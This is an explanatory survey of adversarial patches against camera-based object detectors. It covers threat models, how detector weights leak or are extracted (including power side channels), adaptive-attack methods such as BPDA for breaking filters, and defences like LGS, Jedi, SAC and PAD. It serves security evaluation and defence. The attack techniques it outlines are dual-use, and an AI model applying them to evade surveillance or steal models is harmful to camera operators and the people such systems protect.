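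The project also tests a solid black garment of the same size and subtracts its rate of non-detection. But the 61.7% figure is 148 divided by 240, so it is the total before subtraction. The pattern's own effect depends on how often the black garment hid the wearer in the same trials. If it did so in 40% of them, the pattern added only about 22 percentage points.

TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) relays Swearingen's statement that the system has produced patterns that can defeat all eleven models. The Czech portal Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* reports that, by the project's own account, no single pattern reliably fools all eleven. Both can be true if different patterns defeat different models. In that case, a person wearing a shirt with one pattern may still be detected when walking past cameras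 that use different detectors.

#### The drive past a Flock camera

The physical evidence reported in August comes from a single demonstration. On 7 August, during Def Con in Las Vegas, Swearingen had a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of the patterns and driven past a live Flock camera. The security company Bitdefender reports that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch, but added that the wheels were a problem.

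Assodigitale reports that the camera's alert logs were not published. Centrum.cz found no independent audit, raw logs or complete video when it wrote, although TechSpot had reported that Donut Media, which helped cover the car, planned to release a video.

The drive does not confirm the digital scores, because those were for people in printed clothing, not a car. One missed car is also weak evidence, since YOLOv5 missed the real Peugeot used by Di and colleagues in about 4% of pictures even without a printed texture. To attribute the miss in Las Vegas to the pattern, one would want the camera's log for several passes with the wrap and several without it, at the same speed and in similar light.

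Schneier (2026), writing about adversarial clothing in general in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that it is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. Attackers, too, can depend on confidentiality. According to *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming*, noRecognition has published more of its results than most clothing brands but keeps its strongest patterns secret so that manufacturers cannot train their detectors on them.

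### Leaks from the developer

Copies of a company's weights also exist outside the finished product, for example on training servers, in backups, on engineers' laptops and with contractors who adapt the model to a new chip. An employee can take a copy, an intruder can get one with a stolen password, and a misconfigured storage account can expose one to anybody who finds its address. Weights can also leak after a company shares them under conditions. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week the weights were circulating on a file-sharing network.

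A developer's copy of a model is usually more useful for making patches than the file on a camera. Engineers often compress a model and convert it for the camera's chip, and an attacker who extracts that file has to undo some of these changes before he can compute gradients, as Tracey and colleagues' difficulties show. The developer's copy is normally still in its training format, which supports backpropagation. A thief may also find the training images, or the next version of the model before any camera runs it.

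Suppliers can add to what an attacker knows. Tracey and colleagues found a public repository with software libraries, models and conversion tools for Ingenic's formats. It made a proprietary format easier to work with, though it did not give them Wyze's weights. Wyze could not have kept the format secret on its own, because Ingenic and everyone else with the toolkit could also reveal it.

### Protecting weights on a device

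#### Encryption at rest

With encryption at rest, the camera stores the model file encrypted and decrypts it when the detector starts. Decrypting a 7-megabyte model at 100 megabytes per second adds 0.07 seconds to each start and does not slow the detector afterward. Someone who copies the storage chip or intercepts an update gets a file they cannot read.

The camera has to decrypt the file without human help, however, so it needs access to the key. Tracey and colleagues found that the Wyze cameras they checked all encrypted their log files with the same key, which was written into a program on the device. Anyone who extracted the key from one camera could read the logs of all of them, and the same would be true of models encrypted this way.

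Manufacturers can instead give each camera its own key and keep it in a security chip that releases it only to unmodified software. This stops an attacker who has only a copy of the storage. It doesn't help if the unmodified software has a flaw that lets an attacker take control after startup, because by then the weights are unencrypted in ordinary memory. Such flaws can return even after being fixed, as when one that Wyze had patched in an older camera reappeared in its successor and Wyze had to patch it again.

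#### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the operating system cannot read. If the camera decrypts and runs the detector there, an attacker who controls the operating system cannot copy the weights directly.

These environments can make a detector too slow, because they often have little memory and many cannot use the separate chip that accelerates neural networks. Suppose a detector takes 25 milliseconds per image with that chip and runs 20 times slower without it. It would then process two images per second instead of 40. That may be enough for a doorbell camera, but a car needs faster detection.

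Developers can run only some of the layers inside the protected area and leave the rest on the fast chip. This is risky for a fine-tuned model, because an attacker can copy the exposed layers and fill in the hidden ones from the public base model. If the final layer is new, the attacker can train a replacement on the boxes the camera returns. The result is not an exact copy, but it may be a much better substitute than the public model alone. Hiding only the early layers achieves least if the developer froze them during fine-tuning, because their weights are already public.

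#### Side channels

The time a chip takes, the power it draws and the electromagnetic radiation it emits can all depend on the numbers it is processing. An attacker who measures them may learn about the model without reading its memory. Isolating the model from the operating system does not prevent this side-channel leakage.

The architecture is the easier target. A convolutional layer needs roughly

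height × width × input channels × output channels × filter area

multiplications, where height and width are those of its output. Doubling the output channels therefore roughly doubles the work, and the sequence of long and short layers can act as a fingerprint. If it matches a YOLOv5, the attacker knows which public weights to download, which against a fine-tuned model may be most of what he needs.

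Recovering the weights takes far more effort, though less than their number suggests. If each weight has 256 possible values, the attacker feeds in known images, predicts how much power the multiplication should draw for each value, and keeps the value that best fits the measurements. He can test each weight separately, so a model with seven million weights requires about 1.8 billion comparisons (7,000,000 × 256), which a computer can handle. Testing every combination of values would be infeasible. The main difficulty is measuring the power draw, because a fast AI chip carries out many multiplications at once and their signals overlap. The attacker therefore needs many recordings taken close to the chip. Designers can make this harder by adding noise or changing the order of operations, though these defenses take some extra time and power.

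#### Which attackers each measure stops

| Attacker | Encryption at rest | Trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the public base model | No effect | No effect |
| Copies the camera's storage | Stops him if he cannot get the key | Stops him if the stored file is also encrypted |
| Controls the camera's operating system | Usually fails, since the weights are readable in memory | Protects the layers inside, unless the environment itself has a flaw |
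| Measures power or timing | Does not stop him | Does not stop him without further measures |
| Sends images to a camera he owns | No effect | No effect |
| Steals the weights from the developer | No effect | No effect |

A manufacturer cannot recall stolen weights, but it can train a new detector and send it to every camera, so that the attacker no longer has the deployed model's exact gradients. If the new model shares its architecture, public base model and training images with the old one, the stolen weights remain a good substitute. The mixed results for retrained YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 suggest that the manufacturer should test old patches on the new model before relying on it. Cameras that never receive the update stay exposed to anyone who has the stolen weights.

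## What threat models assume about secrecy

Weights can leak from a camera, a public collection or a developer's server, so anyone who tests a detector has to decide whether to assume that the attacker has them. That decision belongs in the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) adds the attacker's strategy as a fourth element. For example, an attacker wants to pass a shop's camera without setting off an alarm. He knows it runs YOLOv5 but does not have its weights. He can wear a printed shirt but cannot touch the camera, so his strategy is to compute the print using public weights.

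*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists each thing a defender might keep secret, including the training algorithm and any random numbers the system draws while running. It avoids labels such as "grey-box", whose meaning varies between papers. If the weights are secret, the threat model should also state whether the attacker can query the system and what those queries return.

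Apruzzese and colleagues object that such lists describe only the model, while a real attacker faces a whole system. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and spammers do not immediately see its decision. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if ordinary users cannot readily tell what it has decided. A surveillance camera is invisible in this sense to the people it films, but not to someone who buys the same kind of camera.

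### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key, which the users can change, has to stay secret. Modern ciphers follow this principle. For example, the design of the standard cipher AES is public.

A detector's weights are quite different from a cryptographic key, except that both are strings of numbers that the owner keeps private.

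| | Cryptographic key | Detector weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 16 bytes for a 128-bit key | About 7 megabytes for a small detector |
| Copies | Can differ for every device or message | Usually the same in every camera of a model |
| Replacement | A fraction of a second | Often days of training, then an update to every camera |
| Value of the old secret after replacement | None for new messages | May still be a good substitute model |
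| Value of a near match | None, since one wrong bit makes the output unreadable | Often enough for a working patch |

Cipher designers make sure that a nearly correct key reveals nothing. Ordinary training doesn't give a detector this property, so an attacker can make a working patch using a substitute model that only partly matches the detector.

By these criteria, the weights are closer to the system description that Kerckhoffs assumed an enemy could capture than to his key. A better candidate for a key is a random number that the system draws afresh for each image. In 2018, Xie and colleagues built a defence of this kind for image classifiers that randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the range of possible changes but not which one the system would draw. They averaged over the possible changes, as patch makers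 do for tilt and lighting, to find inputs that worked for nearly every draw. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, from the 32.8% that Xie and colleagues had reported under attack.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a manufacturer can still encrypt its weights as an extra obstacle, but the design must remain safe even if someone breaks the encryption.

### The case for assuming full knowledge

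An attacker who has the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, and more. A detector that withstands the best possible patch from someone with full knowledge also withstands weaker attackers, so its owner does not have to guess who has obtained the weights. Other researchers can also repeat a white-box test, whereas nobody can verify that future attackers will lack the weights.

Athalye and colleagues accept that some details may stay secret, but argue that a convincing threat model must at least assume the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

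Published white-box results are a less reliable upper bound on attack success than this argument implies, because patches computed on substitute models sometimes work better than patches computed on the target.

In a military study, Van Lier and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO describe their white-box attack as a scenario in which the system is fully compromised. They suggest that an adversary could get the model through an insider at a partner organisation, by intercepting distributed training, by theft, or by taking apart captured hardware. Because military systems have several layers of security, they consider a successful attack improbable, but its consequences could be severe.

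That estimate covers an adversary who must obtain the model and then gain access to the camera or its video stream, because the "patch" is a faint pattern laid over whole video frames. An attacker with a printed patch needs only the model, so an operator should not apply the same low probability to printed patches.

The study also measured how much the attack weakens when the adversary has a related model instead of the target model. The group trained separate YOLOv3 detectors for daytime infrared, night-time infrared and visible light. A pattern computed on the daytime infrared detector lowered that detector's mAP by 97% for vehicle types the attacker had not used. It lowered the night-time detector's mAP by 39% and the visible-light detector's by 29%. A pattern computed on the visible-light detector lowered the mAP of the other two by only 7% and 2%. The detectors differed in their images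 as well as their weights, so these figures do not isolate the value of keeping the weights secret.

### The case for assuming limited knowledge

Critics of this approach focus on the cost of attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, so the purpose of security is to make attacks more expensive. They also argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who considers the optimisation cheap compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without telltale marks. They found 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three stated a cost in money.

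They also looked for real attackers who use gradients. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, contained no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples. They then studied about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which a security company's detector had been uncertain. Most looked unlike anything in its training data. They examined some of the others more closely and found tricks that were decades old. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with few queries, the first-placed team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of the field.

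Cameras are also open to simple attacks, such as an intruder holding up an umbrella. In tests by Zolfi and colleagues, a plain red film over the lens hid more than twice as many stop signs as the optimised sticker. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

Other work supports the complaint about unrealistic access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared research with practice and found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection software, since real attackers lack its gradients and its makers do not intend outsiders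 to query it. The point about queries does not apply to a camera that anyone can buy.

The evidence about real attackers is weaker than the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* implies, and the slides include the admission "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample contained phishing pages that the detector was uncertain about. A well-optimised page might have been classified as harmless with high confidence and so never entered the sample. Likewise, a person the camera misses triggers no alert, so a successful hiding attack may never reach an incident database. Gradients have also become cheaper to use since 2022. Kalidasu and Ganapathy made their licence-plate border for less than $100 with code written by AI assistants.

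An attacker can optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who follows the same procedure as a gradient attack but generates candidate changes at random and keeps the best.

A threat model can also be unrealistic in what it assumes the attacker lacks. In *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2024), Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues call full knowledge of the target "often unrealistic" and propose a black-box attack instead. The attacker sticks one strip of translucent film, costing less than $7, on the camera lens. Software first searches for the strip's best position, colour, width and transparency, using the class and confidence the detector returns for each simulated strip. The threat model thus assumes an attacker who can touch the lens and read the detector's scores but cannot get its weights.

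If the detector runs on the camera, someone with physical access to the camera may be able to extract the model too. Tracey and colleagues could read the confidence scores on the Wyze cameras only after gaining control of the device, and by then they also had the model file. The assumptions of Tiliwalidi and colleagues better fit a camera that sends its pictures to a server that returns scores. Their test detector was also a YOLOv5 fine-tuned from public weights, and those weights would have given an attacker a good substitute model.

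An operator's choice between the two positions depends partly on whether attackers can choose their target. Suppose a detector finds 70 of 100 people who wear patches computed from a substitute model's weights, but only 20 of 100 who wear patches computed from its own. If 5% of attackers have the detector's weights, it finds an average of 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 20 = 67.5 out of 100. A shop that loses a little stock with each miss can plan around that average, but a military base facing one capable adversary should plan for 20.

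### What official texts require

None of the main official texts specifies which attacker an operator should assume. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists black-box evasion separately from evasion in general and classifies model extraction as a breach of privacy. They write that researchers and others have demonstrated attacks on machine learning under real-world conditions. This is compatible with the search of the incident database that found nothing, because demonstrations are not crimes, and Hyrum Anderson is an author of both works. The guidance is voluntary and does not advise on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application.

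MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit, distinguishes several kinds of access. An attacker may have access to the full model, a query interface, a product that contains the model, or only the physical surroundings that its sensors record. ATLAS lists white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and transfer as separate techniques. Its countermeasures include publishing fewer details about a model and limiting queries, but also making the model more robust.

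Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err and against attacks on confidentiality. A provider therefore cannot assume that protecting the weights also meets the duty to deal with adversarial inputs. The article does not specify how much a test should assume the attacker knows.

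These duties do not apply yet. According to *The National Law Review* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Even then, many of the detectors in patch experiments would fall outside Article 15, because the Act exempts purely military systems and leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation.

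*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries, gives more practical advice on protecting weights. It recommends keeping them in isolated storage, hardening every interface that can reach them, and using hardware protection where feasible. The advice is for organisations that run AI systems on their own premises or in private clouds. A manufacturer can follow it for its training servers, but it cannot guard the weights in a street camera as it would those in a data centre.

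### Two secrets and four kinds of test

A defender can keep the detector secret, the defence around it secret, or both. Suppose that 100 people wear patches and that a filter cleans each image before detection. Without the filter, the detector finds only 30 of them if the patch was computed from the detector's weights. The grid shows how many it finds with the filter. All the numbers are invented.

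| | Attacker does not know the filter | Attacker knows the filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker has the detector's weights** | Patch computed on the detector alone: 85 | Patch computed on filter and detector together: 40 |
| **Attacker lacks the detector's weights** | Patch computed on a substitute alone: 90 | Patch computed on the filter and a substitute together: 75 |

A paper that tests the filter only against a patch computed on the undefended detector fills only the top-left cell. It would report that the filter raises detections from 30 to 85, but this result depends on keeping the filter secret, not the detector. When the attacker knows the filter, it recovers only 10 of those 55 additional detections.

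Comparing the rows shows how much it helps to keep the detector secret. In this example, secrecy lets the detector find 35 more people when the attacker knows the filter (75 instead of 40), but only 5 more when the attacker does not (90 instead of 85). An evaluator who never tests against an attacker who knows the filter would therefore conclude that the model's confidentiality hardly matters.

Published tests fall into different cells. Xie and colleagues tested their random resizing in three scenarios, one of which, an attack on the original classifier without the defence, belongs in the top left. Athalye and colleagues consider an attacker entirely unaware of the defence unrealistic, but they used one to show that a method for detecting adversarial images failed even against such an attacker. A person who wears a ready-made patterned shirt past an unfamiliar, filtered camera is in the bottom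 left. The transfer experiments with undefended detectors fall outside the grid because there was no defence for an attacker to know about.

Lists of defences often omit whether the attacker knew about the defence. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) matches each defence to the attacks and datasets on which it has worked. A defence can qualify for such a list by stopping older patches whose makers didn't know about it.

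### Rules for adaptive evaluation

The right-hand column requires an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues define this as an attack built after the defence is complete, which uses knowledge of the defence and obeys only the limits of the threat model. If the defender changes the filter after the test, the attacker gets another turn. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, add detailed advice on designing such attacks. Both papers study image classifiers and mostly faint noise, but their rules carry over to patches. An evaluator should

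1. state a claim that others can test, such as "the detector finds 80% of people who wear a patch of up to 40 by 40 cm, when the attacker has the weights and the filter";
2. attack the filter and the detector together, starting with the simplest method that might work;
3. replace any step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, while running the real step to get the output;
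4. average over random steps in the defence;
5. minimise a quantity that really corresponds to success;
6. try several optimisation methods, including ones that use only queries;
7. combine the results of all attacks, counting the most damaging one for each image.

The third rule addresses the common problem of a filter whose gradient is zero. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops. But the rounded image still looks much like the original, so the attacker can run the real filter forwards and then compute the gradient as if the filter had returned its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. A filter that cuts out a patch changes the image most where the attacker needs the gradient, so the attacker has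 to find a smooth approximation of the cutting step instead.

The last rule can change a result considerably. If two attacks each hide 40 of 100 people, with 10 people in common, together they hide 70. Reporting only the best single attack would give 40. But for printed patches, the combined figure is an upper limit on what the two attacks can achieve, since an attacker has to choose one patch before knowing which frames the camera will record.

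Nominally following these rules is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences, whose developers had almost all tested them with adaptive attacks, and reduced the accuracy of each to well below the published figure. A common mistake was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked against all 13. They say the tests had not established the value of the underlying ideas, but they do not claim that the ideas are worthless.

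### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

One successful attack is enough to prove that a defence can fail, so a defender has to show that no attack within the threat model succeeds. When an attack fails, the evaluator may simply have missed a better one. For example, YOLOv2 would have looked fairly robust if Thys and colleagues had tried only the patch they optimised to lower the class score.

Some defences make an attacker's search for damaging inputs fail without making the model safer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe defensive distillation, a training method for classifiers that cut one attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5%. It also shrank the gradients that the attack relied on by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. An attacker who follows these tiny gradients barely changes the input, even if a damaging one is close by. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in 2017 with attacks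 that used the logits, where the gradients were still useful.

Athalye and colleagues list signs of this problem: a random search finds adversarial inputs that a gradient attack missed, a larger permitted change fails to make the attack stronger, or transferred attacks beat white-box ones. One defence they studied kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images made to attack another model, and a better white-box attack then reduced it to 30%. YOLO-NAS may have the same problem, because Bayer and colleagues found that patches from almost every other family worked better on it than its own patches did.

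Testing a defence against one patch on more images does not show how well it would stop a different patch. If the defence stops one patch in each of 100 randomly chosen photographs, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that this patch succeeds in fewer than 3% of similar photographs, since 0.97<sup>100</sup> is about 0.05. An attacker who knows the defence will design a different patch, which could succeed much more often.

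## How input-level defences find and remove patches

Input-level defences try to remove the patch from the image before it reaches the detector, an option that remains open to an operator who expects attackers to get the detector's weights. Each defence relies on a property that patches usually have and ordinary scenery usually lacks, so it can miss patches without that property and damage scenery that has it. In a survey that covers defences for image classifiers, Chattopadhyay and colleagues likewise note that no single mechanism deals with every attack.

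All the results below are for non-adaptive attacks. Almost all the patches were computed from the weights of the undefended model, so these tests belong in the top-left cell of the four-test grid.

### Weakening sharp detail

JPEG compression is the simplest of these defences because it does not have to find the patch. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a set step. With a step of 40, a coarse pattern of strength 130 is rounded to 120, while a fine one of strength 14 is rounded to zero. This removes some fine detail from the whole image before it reaches the detector, so a patch that depends on such detail becomes less effective.

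Local gradient smoothing (LGS) changes only the busiest parts of the image. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, start from the image gradient, which is the change in value between neighbouring pixels and has nothing to do with the gradient an attacker computes from the weights. The defence

1. computes the gradient at every pixel and scales it to a value g between 0 and 1;
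2. divides this map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and sets g to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less;
3. multiplies each pixel by 1 − λ · g, or by zero if that number is negative.

With λ at 2.3, a pixel with a g of 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and a pixel with a g above about 0.43 turns black. Despite its name, the method therefore darkens busy areas rather than blending them. The detector receives an image with dark specks where the patch was and anywhere else that had dense detail.

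Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on Inception v3, an image classifier, with patches near the edge of each picture. The table gives the share of pictures the classifier labelled correctly.

| Defence | No patch | Patch on 2% of the image | Patch on 4% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% | 0.78% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.05% | 70.90% | 69.37% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.35% | 18.14% | 2.06% |
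| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.04% | 45.00% | 22.04% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 60.25% | 53.10% | 43.59% |

LGS did far better than JPEG with a similar loss of clean accuracy, but it lost this lead on an object detector. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) tested both defences on Faster R-CNN with 100-by-100-pixel patches at random positions, using COCO and xView, a set of overhead images. It reports the results as mAP.

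| Defence | COCO, no patch | COCO, patch | xView, no patch | xView, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 27.2% | 5.3% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 45.6% | 37.2% | 23.3% | 15.9% |
| LGS | 42.7% | 35.2% | 19.1% | 9.8% |

LGS reduced the detector's mAP by almost a third on overhead images without a patch. Cars seen from above are small and have sharp edges, so the defence probably darkened many of them.

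Smooth patches are a problem for both defences. Attackers add a total variation penalty to make patches print well, and this penalty also reduces the detail that LGS uses to find them.

### Measuring the density of information

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in an area are. If a share p<sub>i</sub> of the pixels has value i, the entropy in bits is

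H = − Σ p<sub>i</sub> · log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

A window of a single colour has an entropy of 0 bits, one with four equally common values has 2, and one with 256 equally common values has 8. The group compared patches with random crops of ordinary photographs and found that the patches had about 30% higher entropy on average. They suggest that a patch has to fit a lot of information into a small area to work on many different images.

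Jedi slides a window across the image and records the entropy at each position. It keeps the positions above a threshold:

threshold = μ + (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>) · σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy in clean images from the same kind of scene. The operator sets w<sub>1</sub> according to how much risk is acceptable, and w<sub>2</sub> depends on the current image. If clean windows average 4.5 bits of entropy with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the weights add up to 1.5, Jedi keeps the windows with entropy above 5.7 bits.

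This step usually leaves a set of fragments. Jedi deletes the scattered ones, which tend to come from the edges of real objects. It passes the rest to an autoencoder, a small neural network used here to complete the patch's shape. Jedi then fills that shape from the edge inwards with colours from the surrounding pixels. The detector receives an image with a smear of background in place of the patch.

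The defence worked much better indoors than outdoors in the group's person-detection tests, which used YOLO as the detector and the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues.

| Dataset | AP, no patch | AP, patch | AP, patch and Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA (indoors) | 91.47% | 39.60% | 88.21% |
| INRIA (outdoors) | 53.22% | 12.17% | 28.03% |

Jedi restored 94% of the lost AP on CASIA but only 39% on INRIA. Outdoor scenes contain leaves, gravel and crowds, whose entropy can be as high as a patch's. The main results do not include Jedi's AP on images without a patch, so they do not show how much Jedi reduces accuracy on such images.

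*Saliuitl* (2025) criticises earlier defences for relying on fixed thresholds for entropy and similar measures. This criticism only partly applies to Jedi, whose threshold varies between images but follows a rule the operator sets in advance. *SpaNN* (2025), a defence against multiple patches, uses a range of thresholds. *ODDR* (2025) treats the patch as a statistical outlier and combines outlier detection with dimension reduction.

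### Learning what patches look like

Liu and colleagues proposed Segment and Complete (SAC), a defence that learns from examples. Its first part is a segmenter, a network that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. The group computed patches on Faster R-CNN, pasted them into 55,000 images, and trained the segmenter on most of these images. They then trained it further on patches optimised to fool it, so that it would learn to mark anything that resembles a patch. The second part completes the outline when the segmenter finds only part of a patch.

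#### One image from start to finish

Suppose a camera image of 500 by 500 pixels shows a person holding a square patch 100 pixels wide.

1. The segmenter returns 250,000 probabilities, and SAC marks every pixel above 0.5. It marks 8,200 of the patch's 10,000 pixels, spread evenly, and 300 pixels on a striped awning some distance away.
2. SAC compares the marks with every possible square of 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels a side, at every position. For each square, it counts the pixels where square and marks disagree and divides by the square's area. For the true outline, the marks miss 1,800 pixels and include 300 wrong ones, so the result is 2,100 / 10,000 = 0.21.
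3. SAC first accepts only squares with a result of at most 0.10. No square qualifies, so it raises the limit to 0.37. The true outline now qualifies, and so do squares shifted from it by up to nine pixels to one side.
4. SAC turns every pixel in any qualifying square black. This covers the whole patch and a margin of up to nine pixels around it. The marks on the awning have no effect.
5. The detector receives the image with the black block and has to recognise the person from the head, arms and legs.

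The third step uses the published settings, which allow up to 15 rounds and set the limit in round t to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7<sup>t−1</sup>. If no square qualifies in any round, SAC leaves the image unchanged. When the patch might not be square, SAC also blacks out the areas the segmenter marked, which here would include those on the awning.

For a fixed limit, the rule guarantees that the black area covers the whole patch if the patch is a square of a listed size and the marks differ from it by no more than the limit. The search for a limit weakens this guarantee because it stops as soon as any square qualifies. For example, if the segmenter marks only a 75-pixel square in one corner of the patch, that smaller square matches the marks exactly and qualifies in the first round, so SAC stops there and leaves about 39% of the patch visible.

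#### Results and failures

In tests on Faster R-CNN, SAC raised mAP under attack from 14.4% to 45.0% on COCO and from 5.3% to 23.2% on xView. It did not change mAP on images without a patch. Some of the remaining drop in mAP is unavoidable, because a patch hides whatever it covers.

Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on photographs of printed patches meant to make a detector report a particular object. The attacker had used substitute models to make the patches. Of 138 photographs, the patches succeeded in 11 (7.97%) without the defence and 3 (2.17%) with it. So few succeeded without the defence that the test gives little evidence of how well SAC works against stronger printed patches.

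A defence that segments patches and blacks them out has three reported kinds of failure. Very rarely, the segmenter misses the patch altogether. Sometimes the patch covers so much of an object that nothing recognisable is left once the patch is blacked out. More often, at least on COCO, the detector mistakes the black block for an object such as a TV, a traffic light or a suitcase. Training the detector further on images with random black blocks could reduce these mistakes, but this requires access to its weights.

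### Comparing each region with its surroundings

*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a defence designed to work without examples of patches. It relies on two differences between a patch and its surroundings.

The first is that the content of a patch has nothing to do with what is next to it. In ordinary scenery, one piece of a brick wall helps to predict the next. Mutual information measures this:

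I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the entropy of window A, and H(A | B) is the entropy that remains once window B is known. If knowing one piece of wall reduces the uncertainty about the piece beside it from 6 bits to 4, their mutual information is 2 bits. If knowing the wall beside a patch reduces the uncertainty about the patch only from 6 bits to 5.8, their mutual information is 0.2 bits. PAD averages each window's mutual information with its neighbours above, below, left and right. The formulas as printed keep the windows with the highest averages, but according to the explanation PAD should keep those with the lowest, so this step is worth checking against the published code when rebuilding PAD.

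The second difference is image quality. PAD recompresses the image at several JPEG settings and measures how much each pixel changes. An area changes least when the new setting is close to the one last used on it, so a patch that was compressed differently from the rest of the image stands out. The difference is strongest when an attacker pastes a patch into an image file. It should be smaller when a camera photographs a printed patch, because the camera compresses the patch and the scene together.

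PAD scales the two maps to the same range, adds them using fixed weights, and discards low values and isolated dots. It then applies the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines every region in a picture without naming it. If the remaining suspicious area covers more than a set share of a region, PAD blacks out the entire region.

This last step gives clean outlines, but it can also remove a whole person. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that PAD tended to mistake people for patches in photographs of printed patches. Like a patch, a person in bright clothes against a plain wall differs sharply from the surroundings.

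### Rebuilding the image

Two defences from 2024, NutNet and DIFFender, use generative models, which learn what ordinary images look like. NutNet uses an autoencoder trained to compress and rebuild such images. It divides the input image into small blocks, rebuilds each one and compares the result with the original. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar content such as sky or clothing fairly well but unfamiliar patterns badly, so NutNet masks the blocks with large errors and passes the rest of the original image to the detector.

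DIFFender uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which turns noise into a picture step by step. The defence adds some noise to the camera image, has the model remove it, and compares the results. Areas with a patch change more than ordinary scenery, which reveals the patch's location. The model then fills that area with plausible content, and the detector receives the repaired image.

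Defences that reconstruct the image depend on what their model learned to treat as normal. A rare but real object, such as an unusual vehicle, may produce large reconstruction errors, while a patch that looks like a familiar object may not. The repaired image can also contain details that were never in the scene.

Zheng and colleagues tested the defences on 11 detectors. Under attack, the average AP for detecting people was 30.74% without a defence, 76.53% with NutNet, 76.12% with PAD and 56.23% with DIFFender.

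### Why natural-looking patches are harder to find

According to Jing and colleagues, natural-looking patches defeat the older defences. LGS removes the edges of real objects and leaves the patch in place. SAC misses the patch if its training images contained nothing similar, and Jedi's entropy map barely separates the patch from a busy background.

Natural-looking patches may evade SAC because they differ from the noisy patches used to train its segmenter. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between sets of patches using a standard score based on a neural network's features. The noisy patches resembled one another, while the natural-looking ones were further away. With one natural-looking design, SAC left AP almost unchanged, at 73.47% compared with 73.48% without the defence. Training SAC on a more varied collection of patches helped, which supports this explanation. Another common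 explanation is that natural-looking patches contain less fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in detail between several kinds of patch.

The same figures show that making a patch look natural weakens the attack. Without any defence, the detector's AP was 73.48% against the natural-looking patch and 33.89% against the 2019 patch. A filter may not be needed against an attack this weak, since the detector already finds most of the people.

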